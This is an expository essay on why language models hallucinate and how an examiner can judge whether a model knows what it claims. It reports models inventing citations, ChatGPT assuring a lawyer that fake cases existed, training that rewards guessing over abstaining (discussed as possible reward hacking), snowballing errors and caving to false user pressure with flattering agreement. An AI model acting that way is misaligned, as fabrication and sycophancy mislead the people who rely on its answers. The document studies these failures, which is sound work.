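Kalai and colleagues use an estimate from Alan Turing to work out how many such facts a model will meet. If twenty of the hundred birds a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species he has seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much the model has not seen at all. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts corrections of about two percentage points for a well-calibrated model with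 100 million training examples, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is nearer 18 per cent.

Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them constantly. An examiner who probes starts with something everyone in the field has written about, then asks for more and more detail until she reaches facts that appear only once, perhaps in the minutes of a town meeting, or nowhere at all. The theorem does not cover follow-up questions, but they lead to the kind of fact on which it predicts the most errors. The model's replies about these facts are as fluent as its replies about capitals.

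Invented references fit this account poorly. They are among the best-known hallucinations, even though authors publicise their work and a typical title therefore appears many times. Kalai and colleagues admit the poor fit and suggest that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database, which may be true but is a different explanation.

The theorem also applies only to models that are calibrated in the sense of *δ*. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, nor would one that looked up answers in a fixed database and declined everything else, but both would be very bad at predicting text. Developers can make a model less calibrated after pretraining, so the theorem cannot explain why hallucinations persist through later training.

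### Why guessing gets the better mark

The second half of the argument concerns grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so abstaining is never the best policy. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses collects about twenty points and makes about eighty false statements. Even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

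Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They compare models to students who bluff in written exams, except that models are always being tested.

The 2026 version adds an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it abstained. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but it also threw away some right ones:

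| Model | Accuracy when answering normally | Accuracy when abstaining on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% |

A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would always reject the more honest one. Scoring that penalises errors can reverse this preference.

### What later training adds

To make a model a helpful assistant that follows instructions, developers usually train it after pretraining, first to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to produce replies that people or automatic graders prefer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Human raters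 often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and reward models trained on their choices therefore score such answers higher. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, cite a warning that reinforcement fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured the change at each stage of training, using twelve versions of three open-weight models and 900 questions about law, science and medicine. For questions whose real source was obscure, the estimated chance that a reply contained an invented citation rose from 4.8 per cent after pretraining to 56.7 per cent at the end of training. (With three more versions included, it rose from 8.1 to 44.8 per cent.) The pretrained models invented few citations because they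 rarely cited anything. One of them gave a citation in only 5 per cent of its replies, against 76 per cent for the finished version.

Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. A simple version of the grading argument doesn't easily explain this, because at that stage the model is copying sample answers and isn't scored for guessing. If the samples nearly always supply what the user asked for, the model will learn to do the same whether or not it has the facts. Kalai and colleagues could reply that developers choose their training data with test scores in mind, so grading still affects the model indirectly. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause the fake citations is "possibly, but not proven", since instruction-following could also explain the results. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

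### Could a model stop at all?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that better incentives could eliminate hallucination. They argue that a model only computes the next token, using probabilities that reflect how common a pattern is in text, and has no access to whether a claim is true. On this view, an abstention is another learned pattern rather than a choice not to answer. They conclude that eliminating hallucination requires an external system that checks claims against a store of facts and blocks the ones that fail.

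Training may be able to make a language model abstain in the right places, even though an abstention is a string like any other. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" if they did not know the species. The share they classified anyway ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All of these models generate text one token at a time, so never abstaining is a result of how developers train a model rather than of that mechanism.

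The test was easy because the prompt offered "NA" as an answer, and a model that replied "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly. The result refutes the claim that models cannot decline without outside help, but it does not show that they decline on exactly the right questions. That is much harder, and Ackermann and Emanuilov's doubts carry more weight there. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* is optimistic, arguing that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

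Another objection concerns what counts as a fact. In an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is whatever the source texts contain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, even if they are true. The 2025 argument largely avoids this problem because it works for any division of statements into valid ones and errors. It still assumes that the training text contains no errors, but the errors in real text should only lead the model to make more.

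### Is it bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Several philosophers think the concept of bullshit describes language models well. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that any process rewarded for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy, fits the definition, and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". Pretraining comes close to fitting, since it rewards a model for predicting text and never checks whether the text is true.

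The main objection to calling ChatGPT's output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense is that he was describing people with motives. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes what he wrote about the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." A program that attempts nothing cannot meet this condition. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* therefore holds that the label misapplies Frankfurt's concept to something that is not an agent.

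Defenders of the label "bullshit" can drop the condition about deception. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *Correction*, a note on their own paper defending the label, say they are "not confident" that chatbots have any intentions, so the soft version is the safer claim. *Machine Bullshit* goes further and treats models as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It also proposes an index of indifference to truth and finds that training on human feedback is associated with greater indifference.

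*Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that the term "bullshit" does not fit everything a chatbot writes, because nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion should. An examiner can set this aside because she wants assertions. Routledge's complaint in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* matters more to her. He wants concepts that identify particular faults instead of blanket moral judgements. If indifference to truth makes an answer bullshit, a model's correct answers are bullshit too, and the label cannot help her tell them from the false ones.

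"Soft bullshit" is a fair description of a model that classifies 92 per cent of the invented microbes it is given, but a strained one for a model that declines to classify almost any of them, even if neither model has motives. The term also leaves out the difference between a person and a model that matters most in a viva. Frankfurt's bullshitter may not care what PGGB really stands for, but he still has to think of four words, and then of a founding date when the examiner asks for one.

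## How much does a run of good answers prove?

An examiner who hears eight good answers in a row will usually conclude that the candidate knows the subject. How well the answers support that conclusion depends on how easily an ignorant candidate could have given eight that sounded just as good. Most people would find that hard, but some language models can do it almost every time, so the same run of answers is weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from one of those models.

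### Eight good answers

Suppose a candidate who knows the subject always gives an acceptable answer, while an ignorant one does so with probability *q* on each question, independently of the others. The ignorant candidate then gets through *k* questions with probability *q*ᵏ, so a run of *k* good answers is 1/*q*ᵏ times as probable from a candidate who knows the subject as from one who doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the examiner should multiply the odds that the candidate knows the subject by this number, called the likelihood ratio.

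If *q* is 0.6, eight good answers give a ratio of about 60. An examiner who began with even odds should now be 98 per cent sure that the candidate knows the subject. If *q* is 0.98, the ratio is about 1.2 and she should be only 54 per cent sure, so she has learned almost nothing from the eight answers. She would need about 200 good answers to reach a ratio of 60.

These values of *q* are illustrative, but the results for the invented microbes give a rough idea of real ones. Eight answers from a model like the one that classified 92 per cent of the microbes would multiply the odds that the model knows by only about 2. A single answer from a model like the one that classified 0.5 per cent would multiply them by 200, provided that the model answers when it knows.

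### Glib bluffers and nervous experts

Answers are rarely independent. A candidate who bluffs well on the first question will probably bluff well on the eighth. Suppose half of all ignorant candidates are glib, with a *q* of 0.9, and the other half have a *q* of 0.3. The average *q* is still 0.6, but almost all the ignorant candidates who survive eight questions will be glib, and the ratio falls from 60 to less than 5. Dependence can also help the examiner. If each invented answer makes it harder to invent a consistent next one, *q* falls as the questioning goes on, and a long run proves more than the formula implies.

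Experts also give bad answers, so suppose an expert gives an acceptable answer 95 per cent of the time. If a bluffer's chance of giving an acceptable answer, *q*, is 0.6, eight good answers still favour knowledge by about 40 to 1, and a single bad answer favours ignorance by 8 to 1. If *q* is 0.98 and the examiner judges by delivery alone, eight good answers slightly favour ignorance, by about 1.3 to 1, and a single bad answer favours knowledge by 2.5 to 1.

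An examiner who can check whether the answers are true can get much stronger evidence from them. For the answers she checks, *q* becomes the chance that an ignorant reply is true, which is usually much lower than the chance that it sounds acceptable. Suppose three in ten of a model's guesses are true. If she checks three of the eight answers and all are right, the ratio rises from 1.2 to about 41. Those three checks provide about as much evidence as 180 answers that merely sound good, but they require up-to-date knowledge of the subject, as Collins's test showed.

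So far we have treated knowledge as something a candidate either has or lacks. But three true answers show only that the candidate got those three questions right, and an examiner wants to draw a conclusion about all the questions she didn't ask.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why examiners can normally infer from a run of good answers that a person understands a concept. People could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

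Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people can hold, including mistaken ones. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of texts such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every text in *S* must be *f*\*. So anyone with a human misunderstanding of the concept will misjudge at least one text in *S*.

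Suppose people misread "haiku" in only two ways, as any three-line poem or as any poem with seventeen syllables. An examiner then needs only two questions: whether a three-line poem with eighteen syllables is a haiku, and whether a two-line poem with seventeen is. Each question catches one of the misreadings, so a person who answers no to both understands the concept. A program that accepts poems of five, seven and five syllables unless they mention rain would also answer no to both, but it would wrongly reject any haiku that mentions rain. An examiner wouldn't test for this error because no person misunderstands haiku that way.

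A keystone set therefore works for models if they can misread a concept only in ways that people do. If they can also misread it in other ways, a model can pass and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages, and call each text that the model misjudges a potemkin. In the earlier calculation, a keystone set reduces *q* to zero for people, but *q* could have any value for a language model.

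### Defining a concept and then using it

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out". It then seemed to recognise, when asked, that the two words do not rhyme.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and eleven psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The models also had to use the concepts in three ways, and the failure rates cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

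| Task | Answers collected | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 2,030 | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example that meets given constraints | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

(The published version prints 0.44 as the overall rate for the first task, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55, which is also the figure in the preprint.)

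The two right-hand columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled the error rate for yes-or-no questions so that random guessing scores 1. The doubling makes the failures look twice as common as they were and conflicts with the paper's description of the rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly.

Doubling the error rate has a good justification, though. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest with even odds, half of its guesses would be right, so doubling the errors would give the share of questions on which it was guessing. That share is arguably what an examiner wants to know, and the researchers state openly that they doubled the rate. Some readers have responded by halving all three rates, which is a mistake because the researchers doubled only one.

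The averages also hide large differences between subjects. In the breakdown by Mancoridis and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to construct an example in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to write or edit an example of a psychological bias. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so each of these results is based on about ten answers. The yes-or-no questions about biases used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements over what a post shows.

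### Models that mark their own work

The second procedure needs no human markers. The researchers gave a model a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If the model answered correctly, they had it write and answer five related questions, then produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then marked both versions in separate queries. The researchers counted a failure whenever the model marked down its original answer or accepted the version with the error.

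In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 made up a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but when it marked the answer, it said they were second cousins.

Across nine models, the failure rate, again doubled, was 0.62, so the marking went wrong about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model marks its own answer as wrong, either the answer or the mark is wrong, and either counts as a failure. But the procedure misses mistakes that the answer and the mark share.

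This argument is less convincing for the spoiled answers, because a model can overlook a small slip without misunderstanding the concept. The researchers also ran a simpler check in which models wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later had to say which were which. The two measures rank the models very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini was inconsistent less than 2 per cent of the time on the simpler check and about 33 per cent on the marking test, while GPT-4o's rates were about 32 and 23 per cent. If both measured how well a model understands concepts, their results should agree more closely.

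### Is a definition really a keystone?

The economics student recited the definition of a public good without understanding it, so a correct definition does not always prove that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme of "out" with "soft" is persuasive. But without human scores, we cannot tell how much of the 27 or 40 per cent failure rate is peculiar to models.

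The researchers anticipated part of this objection and tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and up to four correct yes-or-no answers. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. Models passed in 19 per cent of cases when the keystone was the definition alone and in 40 per cent when it also included four correct answers, which the researchers call a modest gain.

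Ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard, however. A model that answered each question correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would manage it only about one time in five. The result still limits what an examiner can conclude from a short run, because after five correct answers the chance of ten more was below one half.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, suggest why a model might define something correctly but fail to apply the definition. People who can explain something can usually also predict it and diagnose what has gone wrong with it, so seeing one of these abilities is a good reason to expect the others. But a language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which can reinforce or mask one another. They compare it to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the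 next panel, so that the jury can deliver a single verdict without any juror having understood the whole case.

On this view, an examiner can overestimate or underestimate what a model understands. The model may define a concept well using mechanisms that play no part when it applies the concept. It may also apply a concept badly despite having a sound procedure, because other mechanisms overrode that procedure. The phrase "illusion of understanding", used by Mancoridis and colleagues, is therefore too strong for some failures.

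*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise mental states with how well they apply that knowledge to questions about behaviour. On one test, a Llama model scored 99.4 per cent for recognition and 27.5 per cent for application, and the other models had gaps of at least 21 points. The researchers could recover part of the lost performance, so at least some of the ability was there. On another test, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points. An examiner therefore cannot assume that the gap between recognition and application is the same in every subject.

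### Newer models and grid puzzles

The 2025 study tested models that are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on 2026 models, so its percentages describe only the older ones. The closest successor is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which applies the same design to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

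Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted 400 of these puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, they had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five other pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent.

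Some of that drop is arithmetic, since five tasks give a model five chances to fail. Every model passed all five 7 to 18 percentage points more often than it would have if its results had been independent, so success on one task was some evidence of success on the others. On 50 newly made puzzles, though, no model passed all five tasks more than 8 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues ran most of the models at low reasoning effort and did not formally measure how people would do, so their study also leaves open whether only models fail in this way.

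To check how well a perfect score holds up, researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks, excluding those with trivially simple rules, and tested the model ten more times on each with fresh material. It passed 70 per cent of these rounds on average, so a perfect score was a fair sign that it would pass the next round. But it failed at least one of the ten rounds on 15 of the 20 puzzles, which made a perfect score a poor sign that it would pass them all.

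*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with ten grids to solve. The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93 per cent of the puzzles and all ten right on 23 per cent. So it solved all ten grids on about a quarter of the puzzles where it solved at least one. Its average accuracy was 63 per cent, so if its answers had been independent it would have solved all ten grids on only about 1 per cent of the puzzles.

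Beger and colleagues used the same 20 puzzles to test whether an examiner with a limited number of questions can expose more failures by varying them. Giving GPT-5.4 each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, against 20.2 per cent when they gave it a single task five times. Most of the difference came from one task, inventing a new pair. Without it, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent.

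## What happens when a model is questioned again and again in one conversation?

In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit against the airline Avianca by a passenger whose knee was hit by a serving cart. Avianca argued that the passenger had sued too late, and Schwartz's side replied with a list of court decisions, several of which did not exist. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz had looked for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, failed to find it and relied on it anyway. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

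When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts after ChatGPT said that the cases "indeed exist" and were in reputable legal databases, according to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, an encyclopedia article about the case. Wellman's Dr Ranney had fallen silent when counsel handed him the surgeon's book and asked for the passage, but ChatGPT produced the missing text. The *Varghese* excerpt named three judges, carried a docket number that belonged to a different case, and cited at least five further decisions that do not exist as cited. A lawyer who had asked about those decisions would probably have received more invented text.

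ChatGPT's assurance was worthless as evidence, because it would presumably have said the same about a real case. Looking up the cases showed that they were fake, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

The episode took place when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Researchers have since measured how repeated questioning affects newer models and found two opposite failures. A model may keep a false answer and build on it, or it may drop a correct answer because the user objects.

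### Building on a mistake

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called the habit of building on an error "snowballing". They wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When the researchers asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent.

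Suppose someone asks a model whether 97 is a prime number and the reply happens to begin with "No". The model then has to continue from that "No". A statement that a number is not prime is usually followed by two factors, so the model might write that 97 is 7 times 14. If someone opens a new conversation and asks what 7 times 14 is, the same model answers 98.

The false factors result from one wrong word, but an examiner may mistake them for the limit of what the model knows about arithmetic. She can tell the difference by asking about the claim in a fresh session, a new conversation in which the model sees none of its earlier answers. How far she can trust the result also depends on how often the model rejects its own true claims.

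### Three questions in a row, with sources

ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced those errors within single replies. In February 2026, Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, which tests models over several turns of conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, a second language model reads the whole conversation and writes a follow-up question that a real user might ask, so the tested model answers three times. These follow-ups count as probing, although they are meant to be natural and engaging rather than to find the limits of the model's knowledge.

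Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then picks out the claims, searches the web, opens the cited sources (including PDFs) and checks two things: whether the source exists as cited, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and

hallucination rate = 100 × (hallucinated claims) / (claims extracted and checkable)

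For programming, the rate is the share of replies that contain at least one made-up package, import or function. The overall average therefore mixes a rate per claim with a rate per reply.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
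| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates describe early 2026 at best. They are also less alarming than they look, because the judge fails any claim that the source supports only in part and any citation with one wrong detail. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search gave a faulty reference for 38.6 per cent of its claims, but the cited source did not support 83.9 per cent of the claims. The model therefore often cited a real paper for something the paper does not contain, though some of those claims may still have been true. In a trial with about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human markers on 97 per cent of references and 88 per cent of content checks.

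HalluHard also suggests that the models rarely ran out of answers. In law, the judge took up to five claims from each of 300 replies, for a maximum of 1,500. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search supplied 1,454, or 97 per cent. The judge does not count admissions of uncertainty as claims, so a model that had retreated to generalities or started to abstain would have supplied far fewer.

### Does the third answer get worse because it is the third?

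In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues think the models were continuing from their own earlier mistakes. They often saw the same false citation come back. On the research questions, between 3.7 per cent (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5 per cent (GPT-5.2 without reasoning) of the false references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation.

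This is evidence of snowballing, but most of the false references were not repeated. The rise could also occur because follow-up questions tend to ask for rarer facts. A model might do just as badly on the third question if that question came first. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the model the same third question in a new session.

In programming conversations, the rates went down. Fan and colleagues observed that these conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case, which leaves the model less room to make things up. So the number of turns probably matters less than whether the questioner keeps returning to the same piece of work or keeps asking for new facts, which pushes the model into areas it knows less well.

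In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) tested the effect of conversation length more directly by keeping the last question the same. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either alone or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The earlier turns were empty procedural confirmations, talk about related subjects, talk about made-up terms, or hints that pointed to the wrong answer.

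Longer conversations alone did not consistently harm performance. One model, Phi-4-mini, became more accurate as the conversation grew, whatever the earlier turns contained. As misleading hints accumulated, two of the three models, Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-7B, said "I don't know" more often, as a careful person might. The third, Qwen2.5-7B, said it less often and gave more wrong answers. An examiner who had worked only with Phi-4-mini would wrongly take a confident answer from Qwen2.5-7B late in a misleading conversation as a sign that the answer was correct.

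### Giving up a right answer

Human witnesses often abandon correct testimony when a questioner objects, and language models also abandon correct answers when challenged. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, which tests whether a model changes its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They found that challenging models "leads to performance drops". The experiment and the models of that year are now dated. This kind of test also doesn't show whether the model can still give the right answer afterwards.

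*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, November 2026) addresses this with a method called Knowledge Answer Divergence. The method starts with 1,500 factual questions and keeps only those that a model answers correctly in two different wordings, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. A scripted user then pressures the model for up to four turns, first saying that the answer is wrong and naming a false one, then claiming to be certain, then insisting, and finally appealing to a trusted reference. The pressure stops as soon as the model adopts the false answer. The researchers then run several separate continuations from that point, including one that asks the question again in the same conversation and another that asks it in a fresh session.

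They ran eight small models on their own equipment. In the table, the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Questions answered correctly twice | Caved | Right when asked again in the same conversation | Right in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 96% | 11% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 96% | 8% | 89% |
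| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 90% | 54% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 22 | 91% | 45% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 67 | 93% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 174 | 52% | 83% | 91% |

(The last two columns cover only the questions on which the model caved.)

In one case, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, then switched to Belgrade under pressure. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not give it as a definite answer. In a fresh session, it immediately answered Sarajevo with high confidence. Someone who read only the first conversation would probably conclude that the model was uncertain about where the assassination took place.

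The wording of the objection strongly affects how often a model caves. Dutta and colleagues had two people write twelve other ways of disagreeing, some blunt and some tentative, and compared each with the script's opening contradiction. On average, the new wordings lowered the caving rate by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen 3.5 4B gave up only three answers when a user politely wondered whether it might be mistaken. The rates in the table therefore reflect one rather aggressive style of questioning.

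These results also come from small models. Dutta and colleagues gave a separate set of 300 questions to six larger models that run on companies' servers, and these caved much less often. Google's Gemma 4 31B caved 4 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B 8 per cent, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B 22 per cent. Newer models did not always do better, as the older Qwen 3.6 27B caved only 10 per cent of the time. These six are not the leading models of late 2026.

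### Does starting again bring the answer back?

Llama 3.2 3B gave 267 right answers out of 300 in a fresh session, compared with 24 in the old conversation. This comparison is slightly unfair because the final question was also worded differently in the two conditions. A second test used identical wording on 46 cases from another run. The model answered 16 correctly with the whole argument still in the conversation, and 42 when the original question and a neutral acknowledgement replaced the argument. The model could still produce the right answer in most cases, but the text of the argument interfered.

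This does not hold for models in general. In the same control, Qwen 3.5 4B went from 27 to 30 correct out of 31, and DeepSeek-R1 8B from 30 to 33 out of 34, differences small enough to be due to chance. The six hosted models caved 87 times in total. They then gave the right answer 79 times when asked again in the same conversation and 75 times in a fresh session, so resetting did not help overall. Most of them still had the right answer and gave it when the question was repeated.

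A fresh session also discards good corrections. Whenever a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked it the question in two fresh sessions, kept the answer if the two agreed, and otherwise had the model abstain. In 200 cases where a user had properly corrected the model's mistake, the model ended up right in 163 without this check and in none with it.

The study gives little evidence that models give way more readily to good objections than to bad ones. The researchers took 115 cases in which a model had caved and had the user make a further claim. When the user stated the true answer without support, the models accepted it 108 times. When the user stated a false answer alongside a verified passage that contradicted it, the models gave the true answer only 24 times. These small models mostly followed the user's latest claim and made little use of the evidence.

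They also showed no outward sign that the pressure had affected them. Each reply included a confidence score between 0 and 1, and in a closer look at Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, 123 of 124 false answers given under pressure had a score of at least 0.8. Wellman's physician was just as confident about the wrong leg, but he swayed the jury because they had seen him reverse himself several times before settling on it. A reader who sees only the model's last answer can't see any such reversals.

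### Insisting on something the model cannot confirm

The model could answer every question in Knowledge Answer Divergence, but an examiner also needs to know what happens when the model cannot. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 21 November 2026) comes closer to that. It mainly investigated models that look things up, but one of its experiments used no search tools.

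The researchers first asked four open-weight models a large set of very difficult questions and kept those that a model got wrong. They then asked the model each of these questions again, along with passages that either contained the right answer or covered the same topic without containing it. They also varied whether the model's earlier wrong answer appeared in the conversation, and who had said it. In one version the user said, "I'm certain the answer is" followed by the wrong answer, and asked the model to confirm it.

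The results for passages that lacked the answer matter most here, because the model had already failed without help. Insistence raised abstention by 41 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and by 21 points for Qwen3.5. Abstention barely changed for the other two models, falling by 1.5 points for Gemma 4 and 0.4 points for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano.

Gemma's and Nemotron's abstention rates stayed about the same, for opposite reasons. Gemma already abstained about 70 per cent of the time when the user wasn't insisting on an answer, so its rate had less room to rise. Nemotron almost never abstained under any condition. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, Nemotron repeated it in 92.5 per cent of its replies.

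Some of the increase for gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 may come from the request to confirm a claim rather than from the pressure. A model that finds no support for the claim can reply that it is unable to confirm it, which the study counts as abstention. Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two effects. The insistence also came in a single message, so the result does not show what happens after a fourth or fifth round.

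A claim had a different effect when it appeared as the model's own earlier statement. When the conversation already contained the wrong answer as a confident reply from Gemma, its abstention rate fell by 32 points. It gave the planted answer to 160 of the 383 questions on which it had abstained without such a statement. This looks like snowballing again, as Gemma tended to go along with an answer under its name even though it would often have admitted that it could not answer. An examiner who wants a model to admit ignorance should therefore invite it to do so before it has given an answer.

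### Replies that agree and disagree at once

These studies sort each reply into a category such as right, wrong or abstaining, but actual replies can be harder to classify. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements into requests for study materials or academic papers and sent the requests, in five languages, to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replies show how a model behaves when somebody casually assumes something untrue, though the study did not question the models repeatedly.

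The models pushed back on the false statement in 65.3 per cent of their replies, but nearly half of those replies (29.4 per cent of the total) also included praise or agreement. They pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. In a further experiment with 300 people, readers sometimes mistook pushback for neutrality or even agreement. A model can therefore maintain its objection without the questioner noticing.

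### What a reaction to pressure is worth

A reaction is evidence of ignorance only to the extent that it is more common when the model lacks the answer than when it has it. The results in Knowledge Answer Divergence set an upper limit on how strongly caving can indicate ignorance. Llama 3.2 3B gave up 95.8 per cent of the answers it had twice got right. Even if it gave up every answer it had guessed, caving would be only 1/0.958, or 1.04, times as likely from ignorance as from knowledge, so an examiner would learn almost nothing from it. The limit is 1.8 for Qwen 3.5 9B and about 25 for Gemma 4 31B, which rarely gave up a right answer. The true figure for Gemma could be much lower, because Knowledge Answer Divergence did not measure how often the model abandons its guesses.

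The next table shows how often each model in the passages experiment went along with a false claim the user insisted on, both when the passages contained the right answer and when they did not.

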